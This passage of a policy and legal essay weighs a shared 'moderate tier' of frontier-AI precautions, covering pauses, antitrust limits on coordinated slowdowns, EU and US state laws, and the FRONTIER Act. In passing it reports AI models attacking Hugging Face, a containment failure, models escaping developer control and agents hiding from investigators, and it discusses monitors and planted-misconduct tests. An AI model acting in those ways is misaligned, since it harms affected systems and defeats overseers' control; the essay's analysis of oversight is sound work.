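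Developers could wait longer, and Amodei's proposal allows for that. But Lifland thinks that reducing the risk to a very low level would take many years of slowdown and an agreement with China, and he would pause AI research and development as soon as possible while governments negotiate. He would also rather limit the computing power that companies use for AI research than block a model until its safeguards are adequate. Evaluators can measure computing power, but they will often disagree about whether a safeguard is adequate. Amodei rejects a pause as infeasible and undesirable, partly because authoritarian states might then build powerful AI first.

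The objection is convincing about time. Nobody should expect a moderate tier to provide the extra years that Lifland thinks are necessary. It is less convincing about the tier's other requirements, because better-protected weights and monitors that stop an attack reduce risk even if they delay nothing. A pause would belong in a stricter tier, where work must stop.

Other critics worry about the cost. Anthropic warned investors that its safety measures could slow its progress relative to competitors and reduce revenue, and the most thorough monitoring uses a noticeable share of a developer's computing power. A common tier would remove much of the competitive disadvantage, since rivals would face similar burdens. But small developers would still be at a disadvantage because they would need roughly as many evaluators and security engineers as large ones, and open-weight developers might have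 to abandon their business model.

If the low estimates are right and a six-week pause in pretraining delays progress by only a few days, companies can easily accept one. But that would also mean a pause gains little time, so supporters of the tier can't cite the low estimates and also claim that pauses gain a lot of it. The better argument for a short pause is that staff can use it to repair things, as Anthropic's engineers did.

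Temporary precautions also tend to stay in place. Anthropic introduced its ASL-3 safeguards as a precaution for one model and now expects to apply them to essentially all its new models. This supports the objection, but the safeguards haven't stopped Anthropic from releasing more capable models since.

Some of the tier's precautions probably should become permanent. No developer has a good reason to go back to weaker protection for its weights or to records that an agent can edit. But the wait and the limits on internal use are a continuing burden and respond to a particular danger, so the panel could review them every 90 days and publish its reasons for keeping or lifting them. It should have to make a decision each time, because a developer could delay the review to escape restrictions that ended automatically, and the panel could leave restrictions in place for years without defending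 them if they continued automatically.

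## Whether competitors may lawfully agree on precautions

A developer does not break competition law by delaying a model on its own, but if it agrees with its rivals that they will all delay, a court may treat the agreement as a cartel, even if the companies are sincere about safety. This is a problem for a shared tier, because an agreement is the obvious way for developers to trust each other to hold back.

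### What section 1 of the Sherman Act forbids

The Sherman Act of 1890 is the main US law against cartels. Its first section outlaws every contract, combination or conspiracy "in restraint of trade". Almost any contract restrains the people who sign it, so courts apply the section only to unreasonable restraints. A plaintiff must prove that separate companies made an agreement and that it restrained competition unreasonably.

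An agreement need not be written or formal. In *Monsanto v. Spray-Rite* (1984), the Supreme Court looked for "a conscious commitment to a common scheme". Companies may watch and copy one another as long as each makes its own decision. Under *Bell Atlantic v. Twombly* (2007), courts dismiss a lawsuit at the opening stage if it alleges only parallel behaviour, so plaintiffs usually add evidence of private contacts, or of conduct that would make no commercial sense for a company acting alone.

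A developer may lawfully hold back because it expects rivals to race in later rounds if it doesn't, as long as it reaches that decision independently. If developers discuss this threat and accept it together, they are doing what price-fixing cartels do to keep members in line.

Legal 500's *Antitrust & Competition Technology Q3 2026 Update* (2026) contrasts two rulings on hotel pricing software that show how uncertain the boundary between lawful and unlawful coordination is. In August 2025 the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court whose decisions bind California's federal courts, upheld the dismissal of a case against casino operators in Las Vegas. In July 2026 the Third Circuit revived a similar case from Atlantic City, where the plaintiffs alleged that each hotel fed current, non-public data into the software, knew that its competitors did the same, and largely followed the recommended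 prices.

If an independent panel collected every developer's confidential training plans and advised each developer when to pause, the arrangement would look uncomfortably like an agreement among competitors. It would be legally safer for the panel to keep those plans to itself and report only on danger.

Once a plaintiff has proved an agreement, the court decides how closely to examine it. Some agreements between competitors are unlawful in themselves ("per se"), chiefly those that fix prices, divide up customers or limit output. The court doesn't ask whether they did any good, and prosecutors can bring criminal charges. Courts judge most other agreements by the *rule of reason*, which has three steps:

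1. The plaintiff shows that the agreement substantially harms competition.
2. The defendants show that it also has a benefit for competition, such as a better product.
3. The plaintiff shows that the defendants could have achieved this benefit with less harm.

Plaintiffs would probably call an agreement to slow AI development a limit on output. Developers would reply that the agreement resembles a safety standard and should get the fuller examination.

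### Safety as a defence

The National Society of Professional Engineers' ethics code forbade members to discuss fees until a client had chosen an engineer. The society argued that price competition would push engineers to cut corners and produce badly designed structures that would endanger the public.

In *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States* (1978), the Supreme Court rejected the society's defence that price competition would endanger public safety, without deciding whether that was true. Congress had already chosen competition, and the Court held that this policy "precludes inquiry into the question whether competition is good or bad". A group that thinks its industry is too unusual for competition should ask Congress for an exemption.

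In *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States* (1978), the Supreme Court rejected the society's argument that its ban on competitive bidding was justified because price competition endangered public safety. Developers who agreed to slow down because racing is dangerous would be making the same argument about speed instead of price. Acting through an industry body wouldn't help, since the engineers had also acted through one.

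The ruling leaves room for safety rules, because the Court accepted that a profession's ethical norms can regulate competition and even promote it. Developers that agreed to test whether each model could help with biological weapons before releasing it could still compete on price, quality and how quickly they finished the test. But if they agreed not to release any model before March, a developer that finished its safety work in January would gain nothing from finishing early.

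This defence is hard to apply to catastrophic risk, because the rule of reason is mainly about benefits to competition and to buyers, and most people who would die in an engineered epidemic are not customers of the company whose model helped to cause it. One of the antitrust experts in the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026) thinks the engineers' case arguably bars any balancing of safety against lost competition. The same expert doubts that the agencies know enough to do this balancing, and fears that other social goals would soon become excuses too.

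Another of the Chamber's experts points to a long history of industries setting anticompetitive standards in the name of safety. In 1969 the Justice Department accused American carmakers of using a joint programme on pollution controls to avoid competing to develop and install the controls first. The companies settled. A common AI tier should therefore set minimum precautions and leave every developer free to do more.

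### From shared warnings to shared delays

No court has ruled on an AI safety agreement, so the exposure in this table is an estimate.

| What developers would agree on | Example | Exposure | Main reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sharing threat information | A jailbreak that works on several companies' models | Low | Technical details reveal little about prices or plans |
| Common test methods | One secret text for measuring loss | Low, if any developer can use them | Each developer decides what to do about its result |
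| Common safeguards | Weights protected to about RAND level 4 | Medium | Rivals that can't comply may lose business |
| Release dates | No new frontier model before March | High | Customers lose the benefit of rivals hurrying |
| Limits on training | The same 60-day wait for everyone | High | Developers restrict one another's future products |

The order follows a distinction in a legal analysis on Mondaq, which treats sharing incident reports, model vulnerabilities and defensive techniques as similar to ordinary cybersecurity sharing. The analysis treats discussions of capabilities, release timing, training investment and the pace of innovation as closer to anticompetitive coordination.

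Developers already share threat information through the Frontier Model Forum, whose members signed an agreement in 2025 covering vulnerabilities, threats and worrying capabilities. Information about capabilities needs the most care, because it can disclose a developer's product plans along with warnings its rivals can act on. For example, a developer can warn rivals that its model can find flaws in a certain kind of server without adding that a much stronger model will be ready in February.

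Common safeguards are harder to classify legally because their effect on competition depends on which developers can meet them. Excluded open-weight developers could allege a boycott if closed-weight companies made Anthropic's recommendation on known weapons an industry standard and pressed cloud providers to refuse service to developers who didn't meet it.

### The endorsements of 12 September and the lawsuit

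*AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* (Berkowitz, 2026) reports that four leading figures in the industry publicly supported slower development within nine hours on 12 September 2026. Dario Amodei of Anthropic published his first essay on pacing AI at 10 a.m. Eastern time. About an hour later Elon Musk, who heads SpaceXAI (formerly xAI), wrote "Dario is right". Sam Altman of OpenAI agreed at 12:30 p.m. that "we need to pace the frontier". At 7 p.m. Demis Hassabis, who chairs Google DeepMind, called the direction correct but said the details needed working through.

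Six days later, four paying subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google in federal court in Northern California. They want to represent a nationwide class of subscribers to Claude, ChatGPT, Grok and Gemini. *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* (Huamani, 2026) reports their claim that the companies agreed to progress more slowly than they would have under competition, which would make subscriptions less valuable. The subscribers allege that the four took a "shortcut" by replacing individual responsibility with collective restraint, but they don't object to a company slowing down on its own.

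The plaintiffs trace the coordination to a July statement, signed by senior employees of several laboratories, that described intense pressure not to slow down alone. That statement may help the defendants, because it called on the government to support a global effort. Since *Eastern Railroad Presidents Conference v. Noerr Motor Freight* (1961), the Supreme Court has generally protected competitors who jointly ask the government to act, even if they would profit from the result.

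*AI Users Say SpaceXAI Can't Split, Arbitrate Slowdown Suit* (Koenig, 2026) reports that SpaceXAI tried to separate itself from the antitrust class action and invoke arbitration, and that the plaintiffs opposed this on 27 October. The judge refused to let it separate, according to *SpaceXAI Can't Sever Claims In AI Antitrust Class Action* (Mathur-Ashton, 16 November 2026). The ruling was procedural and did not decide whether the companies had made an agreement.

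The public statements alone look like weak evidence of an agreement. None of them set a date, a limit or a way to tell whether a company was complying, and Anthropic released Claude Opus 5.5 later that month. OpenAI did pause training in late September, but it had its own reason to do so because it had just had a containment failure. Private messages could change that assessment. OpenAI's chief lobbyist, Chris Lehane, said in September that the company had been working with Anthropic and Google on safety for several weeks, according to The Indian Express' *US FTC chair suspicious of calls for AI antitrust exemptions*. Talking about safety is lawful, but the plaintiffs will presumably want to know what else the companies discussed.

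They would also have to prove that the alleged agreement harmed them. Legal 500 describes a recent case in which consumers argued that Google's default-search deals had held back innovation. The judge dismissed their claims because they offered no evidence that better search engines would otherwise have existed. AI subscribers would need to show what better model they would have had without the agreement, and when they would have had it.

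### Whether safety work needs an exemption

Amodei anticipated this difficulty in his September essay, where he asked the government to mediate safety discussions between developers or at least allow them, by issuing "a narrow waiver for certain kinds of safety conversations". According to the Los Angeles Times' *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* (2026), Altman replied that OpenAI did not think the companies had to wait for an exemption or new legislation before starting. Lehane also saw no need for a waiver to talk about safety.

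Some companies have apparently asked for much more than Amodei's waiver. Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'* reports that AI companies approached Congress and federal regulators about a broad exemption for a coordinated slowdown.

Andrew Ferguson, the chairman of the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), responded, in what he called his personal opinion, that companies asking for regulation and an antitrust exemption at the same time were asking for barriers to protect them from challengers. Aidan Gomez, co-founder of the smaller AI company Cohere, objected that a few commercially aligned companies should not write the rules under an antitrust waiver.

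Other current and former officials think existing law is enough. Stanley Woodward, who heads the Justice Department's Antitrust Division, invited developers to bring him specific concerns. Jonathan Kanter, a former head of the division, argued that legitimate collaboration on safety needs no exemption because antitrust law doesn't prohibit it. Lina Khan, a former FTC chair, said existing laws could deal with dangerous or unvetted products.

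Kanter's argument that existing law is enough is convincing for threat information and common tests. It is a weaker answer to developers who want to agree on a slowdown, because existing law may forbid that agreement. Officials who think the agreement would be a cartel can defend the prohibition. But anyone who believes that a slowdown is necessary, and that no company can sustain one alone, needs either an exemption or a government order.

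The lawsuit is a good reason to want more legal certainty. The plaintiffs filed it within a week of Amodei's essay, and officials' assurances can't stop private plaintiffs from suing again. Private plaintiffs who win an antitrust case recover three times their damages, and each company that took part can owe the whole sum. If 10 million subscribers each lost $2 a month for six months (invented figures), their damages would be $120 million, and each company could owe $360 million. That risk might lead a cautious legal department to block even useful co-operation.

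Most of the experts in the U.S. Chamber of Commerce panel still rejected an antitrust exemption, and the most common answer was that official guidance would help. Several doubted that Congress would write a sensible exemption, and one noted that agencies can withdraw outdated guidance more easily than Congress can repeal a law. Another preferred that the government regulate developers in advance instead of relying on agreements, because developers' incentives don't lead them to eliminate the risks.

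A narrow exemption with an expiry date seems a reasonable compromise if guidance proves too weak. It could be limited to precautions that a public agency has approved, which would partly address Ferguson's worry about companies protecting themselves from competition.

### What official guidance covers

Woodward's suggested model is a joint statement that the FTC and the Justice Department issued in April 2014. The agencies said that properly designed sharing of cyber threat information was unlikely to raise antitrust concerns. The statement covered technical information, such as a malware signature or a way to block the malware, which would not normally help competitors coordinate prices or output.

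A year later, Congress went further in the Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015, which exempted companies from antitrust liability when they exchanged cyber threat indicators and defensive measures for security purposes. The original law was due to expire after about ten years. It is a useful precedent for a narrow AI exemption, but it also stopped well short of letting companies agree on when to sell their products.

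Companies can ask the Justice Department for a *business-review letter* on a specific plan. They describe the plan in detail, and the department investigates and states whether it currently intends to challenge the plan. For example, a group of developers could submit a proposal for a shared incident database, with rules that keep release schedules out of it. One of the Chamber's experts asked for "prompt (!)" replies, and the agencies can provide them. In March 2020, they promised to answer requests about COVID-19 within seven days.

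Neither the 2014 statement nor a business-review letter would fully protect developers that agreed to slow down together. Mondaq notes that the statement doesn't necessarily settle questions about the pace of development, output, capabilities or release timing. A business-review letter could address these, but only for the plan the companies described, and the department can change its mind. Both kinds of guidance cover only how agencies intend to use their own powers, so private plaintiffs and state attorneys general can still sue, although judges may find the guidance persuasive.

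The Justice Department has reportedly considered updated antitrust guidance on AI safety. The AI guidance it announced on 3 December 2026 instead covers how prosecutors assess companies' compliance programmes, according to STL.News' *DOJ AI Compliance Guidance Targets Corporate Risk* (2026).

Miller argues in *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate* that existing legal options leave developers more room for joint safety work than the debate over a waiver suggests. One is the National Cooperative Research and Production Act. If companies register a joint research venture under it, courts must apply the rule of reason, and successful plaintiffs recover only their actual damages. This would suit a project to build better monitors or tests, but it wouldn't protect a side agreement about when to release the models.

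### European competition rules

A deal between American developers would also have to comply with European Union competition law if it affected customers there. Article 101 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union prohibits anticompetitive agreements and looser "concerted practices". Its examples include agreements that limit or control "technical development", so the prohibition could well cover a joint slowdown.

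In 2021 the European Commission fined Volkswagen and BMW about €875 million for colluding with Daimler over diesel exhaust cleaning, although the three had not fixed prices. They had the technology to clean emissions better than the law required and agreed not to compete on it. Unlike that agreement, an AI safety tier would push companies to do more, but the case shows that the Commission can treat an agreement to limit technical progress as a cartel.

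European law has a written exception for agreements that improve products or promote technical or economic progress, give consumers a fair share of the benefit, restrict competition no more than necessary, and leave substantial competition in place. In its 2023 guidelines on sustainability agreements, the Commission accepted that benefits to society can count if the customers who bear the cost substantially overlap with the people who benefit. An epidemic would threaten AI customers along with everyone else, so an agreement to reduce catastrophic risk may be easier to justify under this exception than under the American rule of reason. If all the leading developers joined, they would still have trouble showing that enough competition remained.

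### What developers could agree on now

Developers could probably agree now on the parts of a moderate tier that let each one set its own pace. They could adopt a common format for safety cases, a minimum standard for protecting model weights, shared designs for cutting training systems off from the internet, and tests in which an evaluator plants misconduct to see whether monitors catch it. Each standard should be open to any developer and based on published technical reasons. A business-review letter would be worth getting first.

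Each company can also decide on its own to invite embedded evaluators. Evaluators who work at several companies would need strict rules against sharing one company's plans with another. Agreeing on misuse safeguards calls for more caution because of the effect on open-weight developers. The companies could publish a common test, let each company decide what result it requires, and leave any ban on weaker safeguards to legislators.

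Amodei's wait of 60 to 90 days needs government action for everyone to observe it. Anthropic can lawfully impose its 14-day wait on itself, but if it promised to extend the wait if OpenAI did the same, that would begin to look like an offer, and a matching promise from OpenAI would begin to look like an acceptance.

The trigger is just as difficult, because in a true common tier a finding about one developer's model would restrict all the others until the panel released them. Competitors who set that up privately would be agreeing to limit one another's research, even if an independent panel made the decision. In a weaker version that needs no such agreement, the panel would publish its finding, and each developer would run the same test on its own models and decide separately what to do. Developers would still be warned, but they would have little assurance that their rivals would stop.

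A government could supply that assurance by requiring every company to take the same precautions, because companies that each obey a legal requirement have not made an agreement with one another. It could also sponsor an agreement, as the US government did in 2020 when it used the Defense Production Act to organise a voluntary agreement on pandemic supplies. The Act gave participants a defence against antitrust claims, but nobody has tested whether it could cover AI safety.

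A court could also impose restraint. Hindustan Times' *Nonprofit groups sue OpenAI, Google, Anthropic, Meta and SpaceX's AI division* reports that in November 2026, non-profit groups asked a California court to bar the five companies from developing more advanced models. The groups rely on California's law against unfair business practices, not on antitrust law. Four of the five companies are also defending a separate lawsuit for allegedly slowing down together.

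## Making a common tier binding, at home and abroad

If a law imposed the moderate tier, developers would not need an agreement among themselves that courts might treat as a cartel. The law would have to define the tier the same way for every developer, specify which finding triggers it, give someone the power to impose the precautions, and require outsiders to check that developers take them. No law in force in December 2026 does all of this.

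The European Union's AI Act has applied to general-purpose models since August 2025. The European Commission describes the Act's Code of Practice as a voluntary tool that helps developers comply. California's SB 53 has been in force since January 2026. New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to Mondaq's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act For Frontier AI Models* (2026). Illinois' SB 315 takes effect the same day, but its audit requirement does not apply until 2028, according to Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026).

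In September 2026 President Trump and the heads of six technology companies, including Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, signed a voluntary White House accord. The accord covers internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee, according to the Associated Press report *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to ‘self-police’ AI development* (2026).

The last three rows of the table are proposals.

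| Instrument | Common definition | Trigger | Power to compel precautions | Independent checking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act and Code of Practice (in force) | No: developers set their own tiers | A release, or a material change in risk | Yes, including withdrawal of a model | Outside evaluators and the EU's AI Office |
| California SB 53 (in force) | Of catastrophic harm only | Developers' own thresholds | Only to keep their own promises | No audit |
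| New York RAISE Act (from 2027) | As in California | As in California | As in California | No audit |
| Illinois SB 315 (from 2027) | As in California | As in California | As in California | Annual audit from 2028 |
| White House accord (voluntary) | No | No | No | External auditor |
| FRONTIER Act (bill) | Of catastrophic harm; an official could add more | Imminent catastrophic risk | Yes, one developer at a time | Licensed verifiers |
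| Anthropic's draft bill | Of catastrophic harm only | Imminent catastrophic risk | Only through a federal judge | Registered but unlicensed evaluators |
| Amodei's November principles | Yes: an agency would set thresholds | Reaching a threshold without adequate safeguards | Yes | Official or licensed testers, and embedded evaluators |

### Europe has the powers but no common tier

The safety chapter of the *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025) requires each developer to estimate when it will have a model above the highest risk tier that any of its models has reached. The estimate may be a range of dates or a probability distribution, and the developer must state its assumptions. The AI Office, which supervises these models for the Commission, receives the developer's full, unredacted framework.

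Suppose one developer expects to pass its next biology tier between March and June, and another expects to pass its own between May and September. The AI Office could see months ahead that both might do so at about the same time. But since each company defines its own tiers, the forecasts may concern quite different abilities. A common tier that every signatory had to use alongside its own tiers would make the forecasts comparable. The Code already gives "moderate" as an example of a risk score but doesn't define it.

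The Code also comes closer to a shared trigger than any other instrument in force. A developer must reassess its framework if it has reasonable grounds to think the framework is no longer adequate. Such grounds include a serious incident or near miss, involving its own models "or similar models", that probably makes the risk from one of its models unacceptable. After OpenAI's models attacked Hugging Face, other signatories with similar models may have had to reassess their own frameworks. But each would have judged the result for itself, because the Code allows a developer to proceed only if the risk is acceptable, with a safety margin, but lets the developer set the criteria for "acceptable".

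The Act gives the Commission stronger powers. Under Article 93, the Commission can require a developer to add safeguards if an official evaluation raises serious and substantiated concern about systemic risk. It can also make the developer restrict, withdraw or recall a model. Since August 2026 it has been able to fine developers up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. These powers don't depend on the Code, so they also cover Meta, which declined to sign it in July 2025.

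Outside checking is fairly strong too. Signatories must give independent evaluators free access to a model's most capable released version and to the version with the fewest safeguards, unless the model qualifies as similarly safe to one already judged safe. Signatories normally can't delay publication of the findings by more than 30 business days. METR's reviewers had weaker terms in October 2026, when Anthropic could have vetoed their entire review.

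A signatory must send the AI Office its report on a model by the time it puts the model on the market, which leaves a gap for internal use before then. Cedar, the hypothetical developer whose engineers had used an unreleased model for three weeks, might not yet have had to report on it.

### What the American state laws enforce

California, New York and Illinois use the same basic template, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026). The codified text of California's SB 53, reproduced by Counsel Stack, defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a frontier model will materially contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or to more than $1 billion in damage. The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* uses nearly the same words. These definitions specify how severe the harm must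 be but not how likely, so "low" and "moderate" could describe the same disaster at different probabilities.

SB 53 makes large developers publish a safety framework and fines them up to $1 million for violating it. In *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) scored twelve such frameworks against 65 criteria drawn from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Total scores ranged from 34% for Anthropic to 8% for Cohere, and every company scored below 25% on defining how much risk it would accept. Several companies have since rewritten their policies, so the scores are partly out of date. But as Stelling and colleagues note, it is still legally unclear what would count as violating a framework.

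A law that punishes companies for breaking their own promises gives them a reason to promise little. A court can check whether a developer kept a promise to hold back any model that gets past a named test, but a violation of a promise to respond "as appropriate" is nearly impossible to prove. A tier written into law would remove the advantage of making vague promises.

Illinois goes further than the other two states by requiring an annual audit by an independent third party, as Levi, Ridgway and colleagues (2026) explain in *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*. The requirement applies to developers with more than $500 million in revenue in the preceding year. But this is an audit of compliance, so an auditor could truthfully certify that a company had followed a weak framework.

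The fines are also small next to the largest developers' revenue. Take a developer that earns $50 billion a year, or about $137 million a day:

- California's maximum of $1 million equals about ten minutes of revenue.
- Illinois' maximum of $3 million for a repeat violation equals about half an hour.
- The European maximum of 3% equals 11 days.

A penalty deters a developer from racing only if it outweighs what the developer would gain. The state fines are probably far too small to deter the biggest companies, although a public finding of guilt could hurt them more than the fine.

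As introduced in 2025, California's bill SB 813 would have let the state's Attorney General designate private bodies to certify AI models, and given certified developers a defence against some lawsuits. Certification would have been optional, so a developer willing to accept the legal risk could have gone without it.

### The FRONTIER Act

A federal bill would require the biggest developers to use private verifiers. Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, introduced the FRONTIER Act in July 2026. Obernolte said in September that he hoped for a November hearing and that a floor vote was possible in December (Saxena, 2026, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*).

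The *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) from Rep. Lori Trahan's office sets out three levels of duty. Anyone who uses more than 10²⁶ computing operations to train a model must publish a report on each new model and report critical safety incidents. A "large" developer must also publish and follow a safety framework and pay for an annual audit. A "very large" developer, with over $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending over three years, must also retain a licensed verifier that can access unredacted records at any time.

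Verifiers would judge whether a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk, which is a poor basis for a graded tier. If a model's benefits were worth 100 units and its expected harm 10, the harm could rise to 90 and the model would still pass, even though its risk could have gone from "low" to well beyond "moderate".

The bill's minimum requirements for every large developer's framework would be a better place for a common definition. A new Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security would have 180 days to set them. The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) leaves developers to identify their own risk thresholds, but the minimum requirements must address those thresholds. The Under Secretary could probably use this power to prescribe one threshold for every large developer. This would take time, since developers would have a year from enactment to publish their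 frameworks.

The strongest power in the bill belongs to the Secretary of Commerce, who could suspend or restrict a model's development, release or internal use if it posed an "imminent catastrophic risk". The procedure has three stages:

1. The Secretary issues a provisional order, normally after giving the developer notice and a chance to fix the problem. It lasts up to 45 days.
2. The developer has 10 days to request a hearing, and the Secretary then has 30 days to hold it and decide.
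3. The Secretary may issue a final order for 90 days and renew it, but each renewal needs a new finding based on current facts.

If both sides use all their time, the Secretary has five days left to issue the final order before the provisional one expires. Together the two orders can delay a model for 135 days without a renewal, longer than the initial wait of 60 to 90 days that Amodei proposes.

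But each order names one developer. A finding about Cedar's model would stop only Cedar, and the Secretary would need separate findings to stop its rivals. The bill therefore provides an emergency power to stop individual companies, but it doesn't create a shared tier.

It may also come too late. *Congress moves at tech pace*, a commentary on the bill, points out that three of the bill's four kinds of critical safety incident, such as a model escaping its developer's control, require no harm. Officials would hear about these incidents early but still have to wait for something much worse before they could act. Fathom (2026), a non-profit that promotes independent verification, supports the bill but wants the government to have tools for closing safety gaps before a catastrophe is imminent, which is where the moderate tier belongs.

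The bill defines an imminent catastrophic risk as "a present or impending catastrophic risk", and a catastrophic risk as only a foreseeable and material risk of disaster. Read literally, a risk that exists today might qualify even if the disaster is years off. A developer facing suspension would argue that "imminent" must narrow the definition, and a court might well agree. Writing the lower level into the bill would be safer. For example, a verifier's finding at that level could require every large developer to run the same test and take listed precautions until the Under Secretary lifted them.

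### Anthropic's draft and the fight over state law

In October 2026 Politico obtained a draft bill that Anthropic had been showing to members of Congress. CNA's *Anthropic quietly pitches its own AI safety Bill to US lawmakers* reports that the bill, too, would let the government block a model only for an imminent risk of more than $1 billion in damage or more than 50 deaths or serious injuries. The Commerce Department would have to ask a federal judge in Washington to block the model, and no other federal agency could suspend one.

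Mowshowitz collected reactions to the draft in *Leaked Anthropic Draft AI Regulatory Bill Is Unacceptable and Troubling*. Charlie Bullock, of the Institute for Law & AI, called the draft "pretty reasonable" but weaker than the FRONTIER Act on emergency powers and on letting officials write rules. He preferred its terms for auditors' access to information. He also objected that the government wouldn't license the auditors, who would then compete to offer developers the cheapest and least bothersome audit.

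Nathan Calvin was much angrier. He says that officials would have to explain in detail why no alternative could prevent the catastrophe, and that the judge would have to weigh the harm to the developer. He thinks the draft would protect people less than existing law does.

Bullock defended the weak emergency powers on the grounds that a president could abuse strong ones against a company he disliked. Anthropic has reason to worry about that, since CNA reports that the Trump administration banned it from the Pentagon in February and that the US government forced it to suspend its most advanced models for nearly three weeks in June. Under the FRONTIER Act, courts generally could not review a provisional order until a final one replaced it, so a company could lose 45 days with no recourse except a hearing before the department that issued the order.

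This is a good argument for quick review by a judge, but it doesn't justify making the government prove so much before it can act. A judge could review an order within days while it stayed in force, which would protect a company from a political vendetta without leaving a dangerous model running during the case.

The draft would also override, or pre-empt, state rules on risk disclosure, outside audits and incident reports, according to Business Today's *Anthropic quietly pitches draft bill*. The FRONTIER Act also includes pre-emption. In *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act* (2026), the Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte argues that a national standard would prevent a patchwork of state laws. Brad Carson, president of Americans for Responsible Innovation, was responding to a wider package from which the FRONTIER Act came when he called state lawmakers a backstop while Congress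 has stalled, in MeriTalk's *House Lawmakers Unveil AI Draft That Would Preempt Some State Laws*.

The patchwork argument is weaker here than for AI law in general, because the three states' frontier laws already share a template. What Congress would give in exchange matters more. Under the FRONTIER Act, the states would lose their audit and reporting rules, and the public would gain licensed verifiers and a federal power to stop a model. Anthropic's draft offers less. Calvin also reads it as stopping state courts from suspending dangerous models, so it would remove that safeguard while making the federal one hard to use.

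Anthropic's position has changed more than once. In June it wrote that states should keep full authority unless Congress passed a strong federal law. UA.News reported that after the leak, one of Anthropic's lobbyists promised to revise the draft, including the part on state law. In a reply to Calvin that Mowshowitz reprinted, Amodei conceded that some of the examples on his list were mistakes. In his November essay, he called for federal rules to be a "floor, not a ceiling", leaving states free to be stricter, and said that compliance shouldn't shield companies from liability for damage.

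The November essay is also the closest of the proposals to a common tier. UA.News reports that Amodei considered two ways of slowing the most powerful models. The law could cap the computing power that companies use to develop new capabilities, or it could forbid them to train or deploy models beyond a certain level of ability without adequate safeguards. He prefers the second, with a public agency setting the levels. On paper this meets all four needs, but it is a set of principles, and nobody has yet defined "adequate", which is the hardest part.

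### Do such rules entrench large firms?

David Sacks, a former White House adviser on AI, accused Anthropic in 2025 of using fear-mongering to pursue regulatory capture, in which companies shape their industry's rules to protect themselves, usually from smaller competitors. The charge has some merit, since the fixed costs of a tier burden small companies most.

The proposals answer this mainly by exempting smaller companies. Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026) reports that Anthropic's June 2026 framework would cover a developer of very large models only if its yearly AI revenue exceeds $500 million or its yearly spending on AI research exceeds $1 billion. Under the FRONTIER Act, a company that spent $300 million a year on AI would reach $900 million in three years, just short of the $1 billion that makes a developer "large". It would have to submit reports but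 would not need a framework, audit or verifier. Rules like these seem more likely to burden the leading developers than to protect them from competition.

The exemption creates a safety risk, though, because officials could raise the FRONTIER Act's thresholds but not lower them, while the computing power needed for a given ability keeps falling. Suppose a dangerous model takes 4 × 10²⁶ operations to train today and the requirement halves every year. In two years it would take 10²⁶ operations, which is no longer above the bill's limit, so a developer could train one without any duties under the Act. Congress would have to pass a new law to cover it. Thresholds based on what a model can do would avoid this, but even small developers would have to pay for the tests.

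The economist Alex Tabarrok replies to the charge of regulatory capture that real capture happens slowly and mostly in private, whereas people are arguing about AI rules in public, and the public distrusts the industry. The October draft supports both sides. Anthropic pitched it quietly, and some of its terms suited the company. But after it leaked, critics faulted it in detail and Anthropic promised changes.

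Capture is a bigger danger after a law passes, when fewer people are watching. If developers choose and pay unlicensed auditors, they can influence every later judgement about whether they have reached a tier. The FRONTIER Act would require verifiers to show that they are independent of the industry, and would have Congress's audit office report on this every year. Licensing is more burdensome than Anthropic's plan for registration, but it protects better against capture.

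### How far "sector-wide" reaches

The European rules apply to any company that puts a model on the European market, wherever it is based. The FRONTIER Act would cover developers "operating in interstate or foreign commerce", which would presumably include a Chinese company selling access to Americans. Either law would give a foreign developer a reason to comply if it wants customers in that market, but would be hard to enforce against a company that has no business or assets there and just puts its model's weights online.

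Most of the remedies also fail once a model's weights are published. Under the Code, developers should withdraw or recall a model if necessary, but nobody can recall files from thousands of private computers. An order under the FRONTIER Act would cover modified versions of a model and later models that a developer trained largely on its outputs. But it would bind only the developer, its affiliates and successors, and people who knowingly act together with them, so anyone else who had already downloaded the model could keep using it.

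A tier therefore has to take effect before anyone publishes the weights. Under the FRONTIER Act, releasing them may count as a "substantial modification", which requires the developer to publish a new report before or at release. A common tier would need a stricter rule that makes the developer wait for an evaluator's answer before releasing them.

Chinese developers are harder to bring into a common tier. Anyone can test the capabilities of an open-weight model, as the British and American institutes did with GLM-5.2, so a common capability threshold could apply to Chinese open-weight models without Beijing's permission. But outsiders can't test unreleased models this way, or check how a Chinese company uses its models internally. The moderate tier depends on this harder-to-get information because it rates the danger that remains after safeguards.

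The United States and China took a small step in September 2026, when they agreed to a dialogue after a summit between Trump and Xi Jinping, according to Axios's *U.S. and China agree to 'super intelligence' dialogue amid AI tensions* (2026). Washington also announced a channel for reporting AI incidents, and the two governments were to hold their next exchange by November. Neither the dialogue nor the channel defines a risk tier or obliges companies to do anything.

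The incident channel could still carry a warning. If an evaluator found that agents running on an American model could hide from investigators, Washington could tell Beijing what kind of test had exposed this. Chinese developers would have a selfish reason to run the same kind of test, since they wouldn't want hidden agents in their own systems either. Such a warning is useful even between governments that don't trust each other, unlike a promise to hold models back, which is worth little unless each side can check that the other is keeping it.

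### What an American tier would achieve, and for how long

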